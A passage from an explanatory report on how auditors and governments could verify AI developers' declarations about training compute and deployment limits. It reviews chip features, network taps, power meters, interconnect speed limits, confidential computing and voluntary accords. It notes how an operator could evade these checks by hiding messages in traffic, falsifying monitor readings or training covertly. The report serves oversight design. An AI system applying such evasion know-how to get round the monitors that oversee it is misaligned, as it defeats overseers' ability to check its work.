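They also want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. The bank can adopt this rule without hiring an auditor. If M's developer won't list the cloud companies it used, the bank should treat the compute figure as unsupported, even if the developer has a sound commercial reason for keeping the names private.

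### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues start from a harder case, in which states that don't trust each other want to verify rules on large AI projects. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people.

| Layer | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that keep trustworthy records of their work | Unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace existing chips |
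| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a secure cluster to analyse it | Confirming from the data that only the declared work ran |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters or similar sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a secure cluster to repeat some of the work | Estimating how much computation the readings allow for |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protected ways to report, and incentives | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
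| Staff interviews | Access to the people involved | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies that collect information about other countries' AI work | Other parties can't easily verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. If the layers are independent, three that each had only a 10% chance of exposing the invented firm would together have a 27% chance, enough for the maximum EU fine to deter it.

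The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

Declarations are difficult to check with power meters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier that repeats the declared work on its own machines to learn how much energy it should take. Any energy use above that amount could indicate undeclared work. But energy per operation depends on the chip, its built-in software and its cooling, which may differ between the two sites. The data centre's owner also chooses the number format and data for any hidden work, and the verifier cannot learn either from the meter. According to the paper, no verifier can carry out this kind of check today.

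Limits on how an operator runs a model need controls of their own. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. That shows the components are available, but the methods are adequate only if the operator cooperates and the users have limited skills. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

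The bank is a cooperative operator if it wants to keep to M's limits. Existing tools could help it do so and record that it did. Those records would be much weaker evidence if the bank wanted to deceive the developer.

### Checking work from network traffic

Several proposals from 2026 would check a data centre's work from the data that passes through its cables. In a design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, devices on every connection to the outside calculate a hash of the data going in or out. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks whether it produces the same output.

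The devices also overwrite technical details of the traffic that someone could use to hide messages. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. Optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light, let the owner see everything that goes to the auditor.

An owner would have to install these devices on every outside link, store all the traffic and accept guards or cameras to ensure there are no other connections. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The devices would not directly prevent hidden training. If M's developer trained M further inside the data centre, the auditor might notice only when the developer moved the new weights out or used them to answer customers.

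The checks depend on reruns that reproduce the recorded output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's exact output on four types of Nvidia chip, if the verifier knows the relevant hardware and software settings. If this works as well in large data centres, an owner could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, and more of the discrepancies detected would lead to proof.

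*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system for cases where reruns don't match perfectly. The system measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less room there is to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. A prototype is planned but not yet built.

A simpler approach is to limit the speed of the connections between machines. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, while separate copies answering customers exchange little. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on four chips in two connected machines. Training sent about 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated the two. The limit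 also exposed a training method designed to communicate less, which had cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

At 1 megabyte per second, two groups of chips would take 39 hours to exchange an update as large as M's 140 gigabytes of weights. Ordinary training would be too slow to be practical if they had to do this after every training step.

Engineers could install the monitoring software in a couple of working weeks, but in this version the data centre's owner controls it and could easily falsify the readings. The limit would also miss training that fits inside one group of chips, and may not stop reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, or fine-tuning that changes only a few weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested small models on modest equipment and call for trials on realistic hardware.

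*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* makes a stronger claim for a related idea. It argues that a data centre could not pass its proposed tests while doing frontier training, even with methods designed to evade them, because answering customers naturally divides into separate compartments and frontier training does not. If the argument is right, it would answer the worry that better training methods will make speed limits useless.

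Cankaya's draft of a complete system sets a target cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For 8,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be less than $24 million, and ideally less than $2.4 million. These costs are goals rather than estimates, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the draft.

All of these systems monitor data centres the auditor already knows about, so they would miss training at any other site. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task.

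### Outside verification or voluntary declarations

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because that approach has often failed in other industries. They think publishing more information would not be enough, since many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They want independent auditors to see those details and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

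In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) answers the objection that verification would expose trade secrets. He cites a demonstration of confidential computing by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. He says the method could work at scale today for commercial models, but might not protect state secrets from a major power. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious and note that the tests had covered only small systems not in commercial use. The demonstration is good evidence that secrecy need not rule out verification, but weaker evidence that developers could use this method for their largest models now.

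The Cato Institute defends a more flexible arrangement, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. It argues that preset rules can be too prescriptive and hold back innovation, whereas a public commitment can change with the technology. If something goes wrong, the audit reports could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Courts might eventually treat the commitments as an industry standard, binding even on companies that never signed.

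It admits that this could take time, and that the accord does not say what happens to a new developer that refuses to join. The accord also does not specify penalties for breaking it, which leaves the government free to punish companies with little justification. These gaps matter for deterrence because a developer cannot weigh an undefined penalty. But the Cato Institute also wants outside auditors. It differs from Brundage and colleagues mainly on how much freedom companies should have to choose them, and the Gujarat experiment supports Brundage and colleagues on that point.

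Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also do harm by leaking sensitive information, slowing innovation and concentrating power in whoever runs it. One safeguard they propose is to exempt smaller projects.

A voluntary declaration is proportionate when little depends on it. If a small developer could gain only $100,000 from a false figure, a $1 million penalty would deter it at any chance of detection above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bank's losses. If M has passed a check that leaves a 5.5% chance that the declaration is false, and a false declaration would cost the bank $2 million, the expected loss is $110,000, well below the $300,000 that even the cheapest audit might cost. With a potential loss of $50 million, a moderate audit costing $1 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the 5.5% chance by more than two percentage points.

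This calculation covers only the bank's interests. If M could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, most of the victims would have no contract with the bank or the developer. The bank might then sensibly decline to pay for an audit that would be well worth the money to the public. Governments therefore have a stronger case for requiring outside verification of limits on hazardous skills than of limits whose breach would mainly hurt the customer that accepted them.
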